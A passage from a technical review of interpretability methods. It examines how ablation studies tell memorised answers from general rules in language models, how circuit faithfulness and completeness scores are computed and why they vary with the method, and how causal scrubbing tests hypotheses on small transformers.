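Du and colleagues also ablated attention heads in the addition network. One pair of heads conveyed the first digits of the two numbers, and another pair conveyed the second digits. The first digit of a sum depends mainly on the first digits of the numbers, and the second digits affect it only if they produce a carry. Ablating the first pair harmed held-out sums much more than memorised answers. Ablating the second pair harmed memorised answers about as much as ablating the first did, but harmed held-out sums only mildly.

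Both pairs of heads just deliver digits, so calling the first pair the rule and the second pair the memory, based only on the signs of the differential effects, would be the mistake Plaut warned about. The result also fails Shallice's comparison between lesions, because the second pair was not clearly more important to memorised answers than the first pair was.

The researchers found a better candidate for the memory in the MLP neurons of the later layers. One neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, so it should have been active for 3536 + 4028 = 7564. The network had trained on the wrong answer 6108 for this sum, and the neuron's activation for it fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its general pattern stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call such exceptions outlier heuristics.

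They then ran the finished network with MLP activations from an earlier checkpoint, saved before it had memorised the wrong answers. Memorisation fell sharply and held-out sums were hardly affected. Removing a separate store should have the same large negative effect, but the researchers had only undone small changes to neurons that also help with ordinary addition. Zeroing those neurons would also remove their contribution to ordinary sums. A selective edit therefore shows that something specific to the memorised items can be changed, but it doesn't show that separate components store it.

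### A trigger and a store

To recite memorised text, a network might need both a trigger that detects when to start and a store that supplies the words. Losing either would stop the recitation and leave most new text unaffected, so the drops in performance on familiar and held-out items could be the same whichever was lost.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, tried to separate starting a recitation from continuing it. They used 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo could continue exactly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the model departed from the memorised text, then searched for connections that controlled whether it started reciting and whether it continued. The starting circuit had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, and the smallest continuing circuit had 14, or 0.04%.

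To remove recall, the researchers ran the model on a memorised passage and replaced the circuit's activations with those from a prompt that led to a different continuation. They also did the reverse to induce recall. They found the circuits using Wikipedia passages but also tested them on other kinds of text.

| Source of passages | Removing recall: before → after with 14 / 141 connections | Inducing recall: before → after with 14 / 141 connections |
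|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 77.6% → 10.2% / 9.3% | 9.9% → 31.5% / 50.0% |
| Emails | 86.4% → 20.5% / 3.3% | 19.6% → 22.8% / 51.5% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 90.5% → 4.5% / 5.2% | 5.2% → 23.8% / 47.4% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the memorised token. Removal transferred well to new kinds of text, but induction transferred only partly. The starting circuit could also stop a recitation already under way, lowering accuracy on Wikipedia from 97% to 13%. The continuing circuits had less control over starting. Lasy and colleagues suggest that they found a small trigger and that the text itself is spread more widely through the model. This would fit an earlier study of the same model by Niklas Stoehr and colleagues, which found memorised passages harder to corrupt than others.

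Breaking a process is easier than starting one, however, so the difference between removal and induction is weak evidence for a trigger. After the researchers swapped the 14 connections on Common Crawl passages, the model gave the memorised token 4.5% of the time and the alternative it would naturally have produced 18.0% of the time. In over three-quarters of cases, it gave neither, which looks more like disruption than a clean switch from reciting memorised text to writing new text. The paired prompts for this circuit also ended in different words, so the 14 connections may mostly carry information about the last word to later layers. When Lasy and colleagues used zero or mean ablation instead, the continuing circuit's accuracy fell to 0.15% or less in both directions, so its apparent function depends heavily on the paired prompts.

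Huang and colleagues provide evidence that recitation also uses ordinary language ability. They continued training two copies of a Pythia model from the same checkpoint, and inserted new passages into the training data of only one. They replaced the model's internal state at individual prompt tokens with states from random text. Only some of the memorised tokens depended on these states, and the model could produce others by ordinary prediction. After a single exposure to a passage, in a training batch of 128 sequences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens if the passage was normal and 5 if its tokens were shuffled.

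The most striking evidence that a small part of a model can control recitation comes from Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They estimated how much each parameter in Pythia-1B contributed to learning a set of memorised passages, then zeroed the most important ones. Zeroing 0.002% of the parameters eliminated exact recitation, while the loss on comparison texts changed by less than 0.1. In models of up to a billion parameters, ablating a single attention head also eliminated it. But they found that the learning was spread across the model, with peaks in the lower layers. Both results could be explained by a small component that triggers recall from a distributed store, or by a distributed memory that needs one particular head to process the prompt.

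Eichin and colleagues tested the ablation on the same passages they had used to choose the parameters, so all the passages were in the discovery set. The comparison texts were also in the training data, although the model could not recite them. The small change in loss on them therefore shows that the ablation spared familiar text that the model had not memorised word for word, but it doesn't measure the drop on held-out text.

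Experiments on toy networks show how to check whether an ablation has erased information or only suppressed it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained 100 small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature. They measured how often an input with that feature produced a higher output than an input without it, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. The score was 0.505 after suppression. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised it to 0.815, which shows that the information was still there but below the threshold for producing an output.

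When suppression training could also change the part that compressed the input, restoring the bias no longer helped. Another repair made the output larger but scored 0.159, because the output rose most when the feature was absent. A convincing recovery must therefore restore the right response to the right inputs. The equivalent test for recitation is to disable the supposed trigger, supply its usual signal to later layers, and see whether the passage returns. If it does, the text was still stored and the ablation only blocked access to it.

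### Many narrow rules

The rule may also be less unified than it seems. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of its middle and later layers were enough for high faithfulness.

Most of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. For example, one was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more likely. Others responded to a range of inputs or to an even first number. No single neuron picks out an answer such as 158, but each pattern that fits makes that answer slightly more likely, and together these boosts make it the top answer. The researchers classified 91% of the top neurons as following at least one such heuristic. They describe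 the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a general algorithm and a lookup table.

To test this account, they zeroed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Other heuristics could still support the right answer. When they instead ablated neurons from several heuristics relevant to one prompt, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to near zero at every training stage they examined.

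Nikankin and colleagues did not divide the sums by whether the models had trained on them, but their account implies what a familiar versus held-out test should find. A heuristic for results between 150 and 180 applies to 226 − 68 whether or not that subtraction was in the training data. Let D be the drop in accuracy on items that fit the ablated heuristic and D₀ the drop on items that do not. If p_F and p_H are the shares of familiar and held-out items that fit it, then

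differential effect = (p_H − p_F) × (D − D₀)

If equal shares of familiar and held-out items fit the heuristic, the differential effect is zero, however important the neurons are. Suppose instead that 20% of familiar items and 60% of held-out items fit, and that the drop is 30 points on items that fit and 10 points on the rest. The differential effect is then (0.6 − 0.2) × (30 − 10) = 8 points, even though the network processes familiar and held-out items in the same way. This formula assumes that the drop depends only on whether an item fits, so researchers would also need to match the items for difficulty and for how many other heuristics support them.

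Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit may have damaged arithmetic by disrupting memorised sums, a general method for addition, or narrow heuristics. The heuristics explanation is limited by its reliance on human judgement, because Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic by looking at activation patterns. A more general method could look like a collection of simple patterns when one examines its neurons individually.

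### New items without a general rule

A network can also answer new items by analogy with stored ones. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an updated version of Berko's invented-word test. English turns some adjectives into nouns with "-ity" ("available", "availability") and others with "-ness" ("selfish", "selfishness"). The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of four adjective endings, made sure none appeared in the training data of the language model GPT-J, and recorded which noun the model preferred.

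They compared its choices with those of two simpler models fitted to the same data. One learned rules, and the other stored examples and chose the ending whose examples were most similar to the new word. Each model had two versions, one that counted each word once and one that counted it every time it appeared.

| Adjective ending | Agreement of rule models with GPT-J | Agreement of example model, counting every appearance | Agreement of example model, counting each word once |
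|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8–66.2% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| -ous | 61.3–65.7% | 70.3% | 61.0% |

The regular endings could not distinguish the accounts, so success on new words like "friquish" is no evidence against analogy. Analogy has a modest advantage on the irregular endings, but this depends on counting every appearance of a word, and for "-ive" it was not statistically significant against the better rule model. For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule models chose "-ity", the usual ending for similar words. GPT-J chose "-ness", as did the example model that counted every appearance, which gave great weight to the common word "manipulativeness".

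Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about nouns it had seen often, even those with regular endings. A network with a rule and a separate memory for familiar words could show the same effect of frequency, so this finding does not establish their conclusion that GPT-J uses no rules for any of these words. The evidence from invented words is more relevant to how the model handles new items, and it counts against the particular rules they tested.

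Other apparent signs of abstraction can occur in models that cannot handle new items at all. Jian and Manning reported that GPT-2 learned to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it learned to distinguish verbs within a class. They took this as evidence that abstract knowledge comes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced this order with two pure memorisers. For every verb, each memoriser kept a separate estimate of which words follow it, and nothing learned about one verb affected another.

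The first memoriser moved smoothly from treating all next words as equally likely towards each verb's true distribution:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform distribution + α × true distribution

Here α rises from 0 to 1 during learning. The second counted the words it saw after each verb and added a constant k to every count:

estimated probability of a word = (its count + k) / (n + kV)

In this formula, n is the number of words seen after the verb and V is the size of the vocabulary. A larger k makes the memoriser respond less to any one observation.

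The first memoriser appeared to learn classes first in 85% of runs. The second never did when k was 0.1 or less, but did in 40% of runs at k = 0.5 and 70% at k = 1. This happened because of how Jian and Manning defined the two events. They counted a class as learned once enough verbs were consistently closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances. They counted individual differences as learned only when the average distance within a class passed a fixed threshold. When all the estimates move slowly away from the same starting point, the condition for classes is easier to meet early on.

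These memorisers reproduced the order of learning, but not success on new items. They cannot produce a useful output for a verb they have never encountered, so success on new items would still rule them out, though not the kind of example model that Hofmann and colleagues used, which compares a new item with stored ones. Houghton and Kapatsinski add that the distinction between examples and abstractions may be unclear in a neural network, because what a network learns about "give" includes much of what "give" shares with "sell". If so, no ablation could remove all the item-specific knowledge and leave the class knowledge intact.

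### Predictions that could separate the accounts

The differential effect alone cannot separate these mechanisms, but they predict different responses to more specific interventions.

| Account | Intervention | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule and memory | Remove an intermediate result that only the rule needs | Held-out answers fail, while memorised wrong answers survive |
| Memory built on the rule | Remove the same intermediate result | Both held-out answers and memorised wrong answers suffer |
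| Trigger and store | Disable the trigger, then supply its usual signal to later layers | The memorised text returns |
| Many narrow rules | Ablate one heuristic | Items that fit its pattern suffer, whether familiar or held-out |
| Analogy with stored examples | Remove the stored examples most similar to a new item | The answer to the new item changes, especially if those examples were common |

The last two are the hardest to tell apart, because a very narrow rule and a group of similar examples cover almost the same items. "Pepulative" could be used to test which applies. If GPT-J produces "-ness" by analogy with "manipulativeness", removing only that stored word should make "-ity" more likely. If it uses a rule, even a narrow one, removing the word should make little difference.

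## What do faithfulness scores and ablation standards measure instead?

Unlike a familiar versus held-out test, a faithfulness score, which is the usual evidence for a circuit, comes from a single set of prompts.

### The faithfulness formula

To get a faithfulness score, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance remains. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) expresses the result as a ratio, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing ways of finding circuits, also use:

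f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, averaged over the prompts. G is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the whole model.

The measure is often a logit difference. For the sentence about Anna and Tom, this is the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". Suppose the average difference is 4.0 for the whole model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 3.3 for the circuit. Then f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. On a prompt with these values, the whole model would give the right name about 55 times the probability of the wrong one, and the circuit would give it about 27 times.

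The score can also exceed 1. Some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer, so a circuit without them may favour "Anna" more strongly than the whole model does. Whether that counts as success depends on the researcher's aim, so Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and summarise the curve in two ways. One summary improves as scores rise, even above 1, while the other worsens as they move away from 1 in either direction.

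### Keeping the circuit or removing it

A high faithfulness score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, at least under the chosen ablation. It doesn't show that the model needs the circuit. To test necessity, researchers ablate the circuit and leave everything else running. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put the result on the same scale and call it completeness:

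completeness = (m(G without C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Despite the name, the ideal completeness score is 0, because the rest of the model can't do the task without a complete circuit. If the model in the example still had a logit difference of 3.0 without the circuit, the circuit's completeness score would be 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71. The circuit alone could then do 80% of the task and the rest of the model 71%, which can happen if the model has two routes to the answer and the researcher found only one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that a faithful circuit is not guaranteed to be complete.

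Arora and colleagues studied how an eight-billion-parameter model matches verbs to their subjects, and came close to the ideal on both measures with about 200 MLP neurons. They used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to evaluate it.

The study that found GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification used a stricter definition of completeness. Removing any subset of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the whole model should leave the two performing alike. But a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million subsets, which is too many to check. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that small samples of subsets can be unreliable and removes the whole circuit instead.

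A third criterion, minimality, requires that the circuit have no unnecessary parts. Removing one part at a time tests this poorly, because a useful part can look unnecessary if another part can replace it. For each part, the GPT-2 researchers therefore looked for a set of other parts whose removal would make that part matter.

The same circuit illustrates how backup heads distort tests of necessity. Its primary heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if these fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored both groups by how much the logit difference fell when they replaced the heads' activations. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. They then held varying sets of later components at their original values to prevent them from compensating. With this change, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads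 0.60.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a measure that resembles the differential effect. They call the share of performance lost when a circuit is gone its "kill" score, which is 1 minus completeness. Their "net" score is the kill score on the circuit's own task minus its average kill score on other tasks. A circuit with scores of 0.9 on its own task and 0.2 on average elsewhere has a net score of 0.7. (They cap the first number at 1 and count any improvement on another task as zero damage.)

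| Measure | What the researcher ablates | Items | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | One set | 1 |
| Completeness | The circuit | One set | 0 |
| Net | The circuit | Its own task and other tasks | 1 |
| Differential effect | The named parts | Familiar and held-out items of one task | Depends on the claim |

The familiar versus held-out test therefore compares two tests of necessity. It doesn't measure whether the named parts could do the task alone.

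### What an average can hide

Suppose a researcher evaluates a circuit on 1,000 prompts, 900 familiar and 100 held-out. The whole model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, and the empty circuit has a difference of 0. The circuit contains only stored answers, so its logit difference is 4 on familiar prompts and 0 on held-out ones. Its average across all prompts is 3.6, so its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9.

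A circuit that recovered 90% of the logit difference on every prompt would get the same score, and a circuit that mixes two mechanisms might too. If half the prompts were held-out, the score of the circuit with stored answers would fall to 0.5, even though neither the circuit nor the model had changed.

This calculation assumes the model is equally confident on both kinds of prompt. If its logit difference were only 1 on held-out prompts, the model's average would be 3.7 and the circuit's faithfulness would rise to 3.6 / 3.7, or 0.97. The circuit would still fail on every held-out prompt, but those prompts would contribute less to the total. Scoring the two groups separately would give 1 for familiar prompts and 0 for held-out prompts in either case.

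### How much the method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make when measuring faithfulness:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections between them, or whole paths from input to output
- what to replace the activations with
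- whether to ablate at every token or only at specific ones
- whether to disrupt a normal run or restore parts of a disrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same methodological choices. They then varied some of these choices for the indirect object identification circuit, which had a published score of 87%. The published test used mean ablation on whole heads and spared the circuit's heads only at particular tokens. When Miller and colleagues ablated single connections instead, the median score rose to well over 100%. This is awkward because the new test matches the original claim, which was about particular connections at particular tokens, better than the published test does. Ablating at every token lowered the scores, and so did replacing activations with those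 from another prompt instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the ratios gave much higher scores. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the first method gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. The second averages 75% and 200% to get 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average, but not on many individual prompts.

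Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researcher's method, and that "the ablation partly determines the task". For example, mean ablation preserves the information that a name should come next, because that information is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation removes this information, so to remain faithful under it, a circuit must also include the parts that make the model output a name.

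They demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so they could check which connections it used. The program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Swapping in an activation from another input leaves that information intact, but zeroing the connection destroys it. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model and a second one. The algorithms' results were perfect once Miller and colleagues stopped counting connections that matter only under zero ablation as part of the correct circuit.

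This explains why two reasonable ablations can produce different circuits. It justifies the effect of averaging in a different order less well, because changing the order doesn't change the network or correspond to a different task.

Later researchers have made scores easier to compare, but the scores are no less sensitive to the ablation method. MIB fixes the scoring formula and the alternative prompt that supplies each replacement activation. In its comparisons, circuits found with this kind of replacement scored higher than those found with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the evaluation used the same kind of replacement. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that when the ablation method was changed from swapped activations to mean ablation, circuits for completing code documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

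The unit of ablation also matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only a circuit's connections with keeping every outgoing connection from the components where those connections start. Keeping the larger set raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

For individual prompts, the problem is often a small denominator. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, describe a multiple-choice question on which the model's score was −0.04 normally and −0.16 on an altered version of the question. The circuit scored 0.10, for a faithfulness of 2.15. Wu and Barez propose a replacement:

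1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1)

This score always lies between 0 and 1, which makes averages more stable, but it discards the direction of the error. Their circuit with a faithfulness of 2.15 and another with −1.57 both get 0.

### Testing circuits against chance

A faithfulness of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests.

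- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to those of the whole model.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

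They applied the tests to six published circuits. The two in models with hand-written programs fitted the ideal properties well. Of the four in trained models, the circuit for induction (continuing a repeated sequence) passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for code documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for indirect object identification and for choosing a later year passed none. About 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and 50% in the later-year circuit could be removed with little or no loss of faithfulness.

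The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The two that had failed every test were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when Shi and colleagues ablated by replacing activations with those from altered prompts, ablating either of the two failing circuits did more damage than ablating the whole model. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

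A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. Passing the equivalence or independence test means that the researchers did not detect a problem, and they did not measure how often these tests would miss one. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with others in the same trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing it with explanations found in networks whose computation is random, such as networks with random weights. The p-value is then (1 + the number of random networks whose explanations score at least as well) / (1 + the number of random networks). If none of 99 random networks yields an explanation that scores as well, p = 1/100. This test guards against search methods that find high-scoring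 circuits even in random networks.

### A good score may not identify the cause

In causal inference, evidence identifies a cause if only one cause is compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often skip this step, and summarise their argument as "validation is not identification". Faithfulness, completeness and ablation effects measure what changed when a researcher intervened. To conclude that a particular circuit was responsible, the researcher must also assume that the circuit covers every route to the answer, that the intervention did not activate a dormant route, and that the performance measure captures the behaviour of interest. Ablation in GPT-2 can violate the second assumption by activating backup heads.

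Lin and Liu want researchers to list such assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions, and five treated a validation score as causal support without separating the two. In a second sample of 30 papers, between 19 and 26 did so, depending on how strictly Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders. The coders had only the titles, abstracts and basic details of those 30 papers, so they couldn't tell what the main texts left out. The argument doesn't depend on these counts, because a causal conclusion needs the assumptions however many papers state them.

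In another paper titled *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) match claims to evidence using three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished. Applied to a memory claim, they are:

1. Association: these neurons are more active on familiar items.
2. Intervention: ablating these neurons lowers average accuracy on familiar items.
3. Counterfactual: without these neurons, the network would have got this particular item wrong.

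Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues also warn against treating a circuit that can produce the behaviour as the circuit that does produce it. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Their coding relied on verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some of these mismatches may be due to loose wording.

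The third level is easier to study in a neural network than in a patient, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with the neurons disabled. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. GPT-2's primary heads got very different scores depending on whether later components could change in response or were held fixed. Both scores describe what would have happened without those heads, but under different conditions.

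There is also good evidence that circuits are not unique. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Li and Subramani found that circuits from two search methods for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that a single method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

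### Whether the familiar versus held-out test does better

The test measures familiar and held-out items separately, so averaging doesn't hide a difference between the two groups. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a researcher who ablated the stored answers could see that only the familiar prompts depended on them. But each group's result is still an average and may hide differences within the group.

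The choice of ablation can change even the sign of the differential effect, because comparing two groups under the same ablation cancels only the damage common to both. For example, suppose a neuron that helps to store answers has an activation of 5 on familiar items and 0 on held-out ones. If 90% of the reference set is familiar, the neuron's mean activation is 4.5. Mean ablation changes its activation by 0.5 on familiar items and by 4.5 on held-out items, where the change may push the network towards a wrong answer. The differential effect could therefore be positive, as if the neuron carried a rule. Zero ablation changes the activation by 5 on familiar items and not at all on held-out ones, so any differential effect would be negative.

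A selective effect is therefore more convincing if it appears under several kinds of ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports such an effect in a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating a group of attention heads lowered accuracy on this altered addition to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%. The result was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method that chose a replacement for each prompt.

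Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either apply a rule (copying a token from the prompt) or answer from a memorised list of pairs, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two abilities relied on different groups of components. Their circuit-finding method then also detected differences in structure and function. The two kinds of test can therefore agree when the mechanisms are separate, though the cue makes the separation unusually clear in this task.

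The assumption about dormant routes remains a problem. If ablating a rule barely lowers accuracy on familiar items, the network may normally answer them from memory, or it may normally use the rule and switch to memory only after the ablation. Both explanations predict a small drop on familiar items and a large one on held-out items. Holding later components at their original values, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did, could help distinguish them. If accuracy on familiar items then collapsed, memory was probably only a backup.

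## What does causal scrubbing test?

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what information a part of a network carries by swapping its activations between inputs. If the part only checks whether a number is greater than 3, then its activation for 5 should work just as well when the number is 8. Ablating the part can show that the network needs it, but usually not what information it carries. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

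### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis has three pieces:

- a graph of the model's computation, with a node for each part and arrows showing which parts feed into which
- a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, in which each node computes something a person can understand
- a map that matches each node of the explanation to a node of the model

If a node of the model has no match, the hypothesis implies that it doesn't matter.

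In an example from Chan and colleagues, a model receives three numbers and must say whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Parts A, B and C feed into part D, which gives the answer. According to the hypothesis, A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are then interchangeable at A, because both begin with a number greater than 3, but not at B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

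Scrubbing works backwards from the output. Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".

1. For D, pick a random input for which the explanation also gives "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, pick a random input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees on the second number, such as (1, 3, 6).
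3. Compute A with 9 as the first number and take the other two numbers from a random input, since A should ignore them. Compute B in the same way, with 3 as the second number.
4. Run C on a random input.
5. Feed the three activations into D and score its output against the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer "yes", even though its parts have been working on different inputs. Repeating this for many reference inputs gives an average loss, which Chan and colleagues convert to a percentage:

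share of loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the original model's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is its loss when the right answers are shuffled among the inputs. A faithfulness score uses a similar ratio, but it leaves the circuit running on the current prompt. Scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit, so it tests what the circuit's parts represent and whether they are sufficient.

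### Balanced parentheses

Chan and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer transformer that judges whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The model classified about 99.99% of the random test strings correctly. A balanced string has equal numbers of open and closed parentheses, and counting from right to left, the open ones never outnumber the closed ones. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that two attention heads compared the total counts and a third checked the running count.

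| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the totals, and a third checks the running count | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an open parenthesis | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with details of where the two heads get their information | 88% | 87% |
| As in the second row, with details of what the third head reads at each position | 84% | 88% |
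| Both sets of details together | 72% | 82% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% revealed a mistake in the first hypothesis. Chan and colleagues point out that the need for a correction would not have been obvious from the 88% alone.

The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a guesser that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. Shuffling the answers produces a loss of 4.30, because the model is then confidently wrong much of the time. On this scale, the guesser would recover about 87% of the loss. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right about 74% of the time. Even the most detailed hypothesis reached 82%, so it captured something, but this is far below the model's own accuracy.

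Scrubbing can also give a low score to a nearly correct hypothesis. To test what the third head reads, the researchers took its input at each position from a different string. A misleading sign of imbalance at one position could make the model answer "unbalanced". If a description were right 99% of the time at each of 40 positions, independently, it would be right at all of them only 67% of the time. The first version of this hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss. The figure rose to 84% after the researchers allowed for an early head that attends a little to parentheses on its left as well as those on its right.

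### Induction

The second model had two layers, each with eight attention heads and no MLP, and could perform induction. For example, it split "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so after seeing the name once, it should predict "ley" after the next "urs".

In the standard account, a head in the first layer tags each token with the one before it, so "ley" gets the tag "urs". An induction head in the second layer then finds an earlier token whose tag matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. To do this, it compares a query, which encodes the tag to find, with a key at each earlier position, and copies the value from the position where they match.

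*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that running the induction heads on unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it closed, so the percentages are not comparable with those for parentheses. The score was 90% when the values were restricted to the information in the standard account, 79% when the keys were, 51% when the queries were, and 35% when all three were restricted at once.

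The researchers then revised the hypothesis several times:

- Including the average contribution of all the first-layer heads raised the score to 62%.
- Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%.
- Leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed in the queries and keys raised it to 91%, but the hypothesis then said little about what those heads did.
- Three of these heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Treating them as if they attended only to the current token, and scrubbing the previous-token head again, gave 86%.
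- Describing some cases in which the previous-token head looks elsewhere, such as after certain quotation marks, gave 89%.

The researchers preferred the version that scored 86% because it made more specific claims than the one that scored 91%. The score can therefore rank two hypotheses only if they are about equally specific. They also developed and scored every version on the same selection of text, so the 89% is a result on the discovery set. The selection favoured tokens after which induction tends to help.

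It is unclear how high a score an explanation needs. In a later comment on Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a shorter account of the method, one of the method's creators said they were "pretty confused" about what the numbers mean, but would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%. Few circuits score that high. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models that should be easier to understand because most of their weights are zero, but reports that even their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. It relies on mean ablation instead, arguing that putting a model into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than it helps.

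### Swapping 2 + 5 and 3 + 4

Suppose a researcher claims that a network for addition modulo 113 computes the sum and uses only that sum in its later steps. The pairs 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 both make 7, so if the claim is true, their activations should be interchangeable once the network has computed the sum.

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the researcher could run 2 + 5 but replace the angle on one dial with the angle from 3 + 4. Both sums equal 7, so every dial would still represent 7 and the network should still answer 7.

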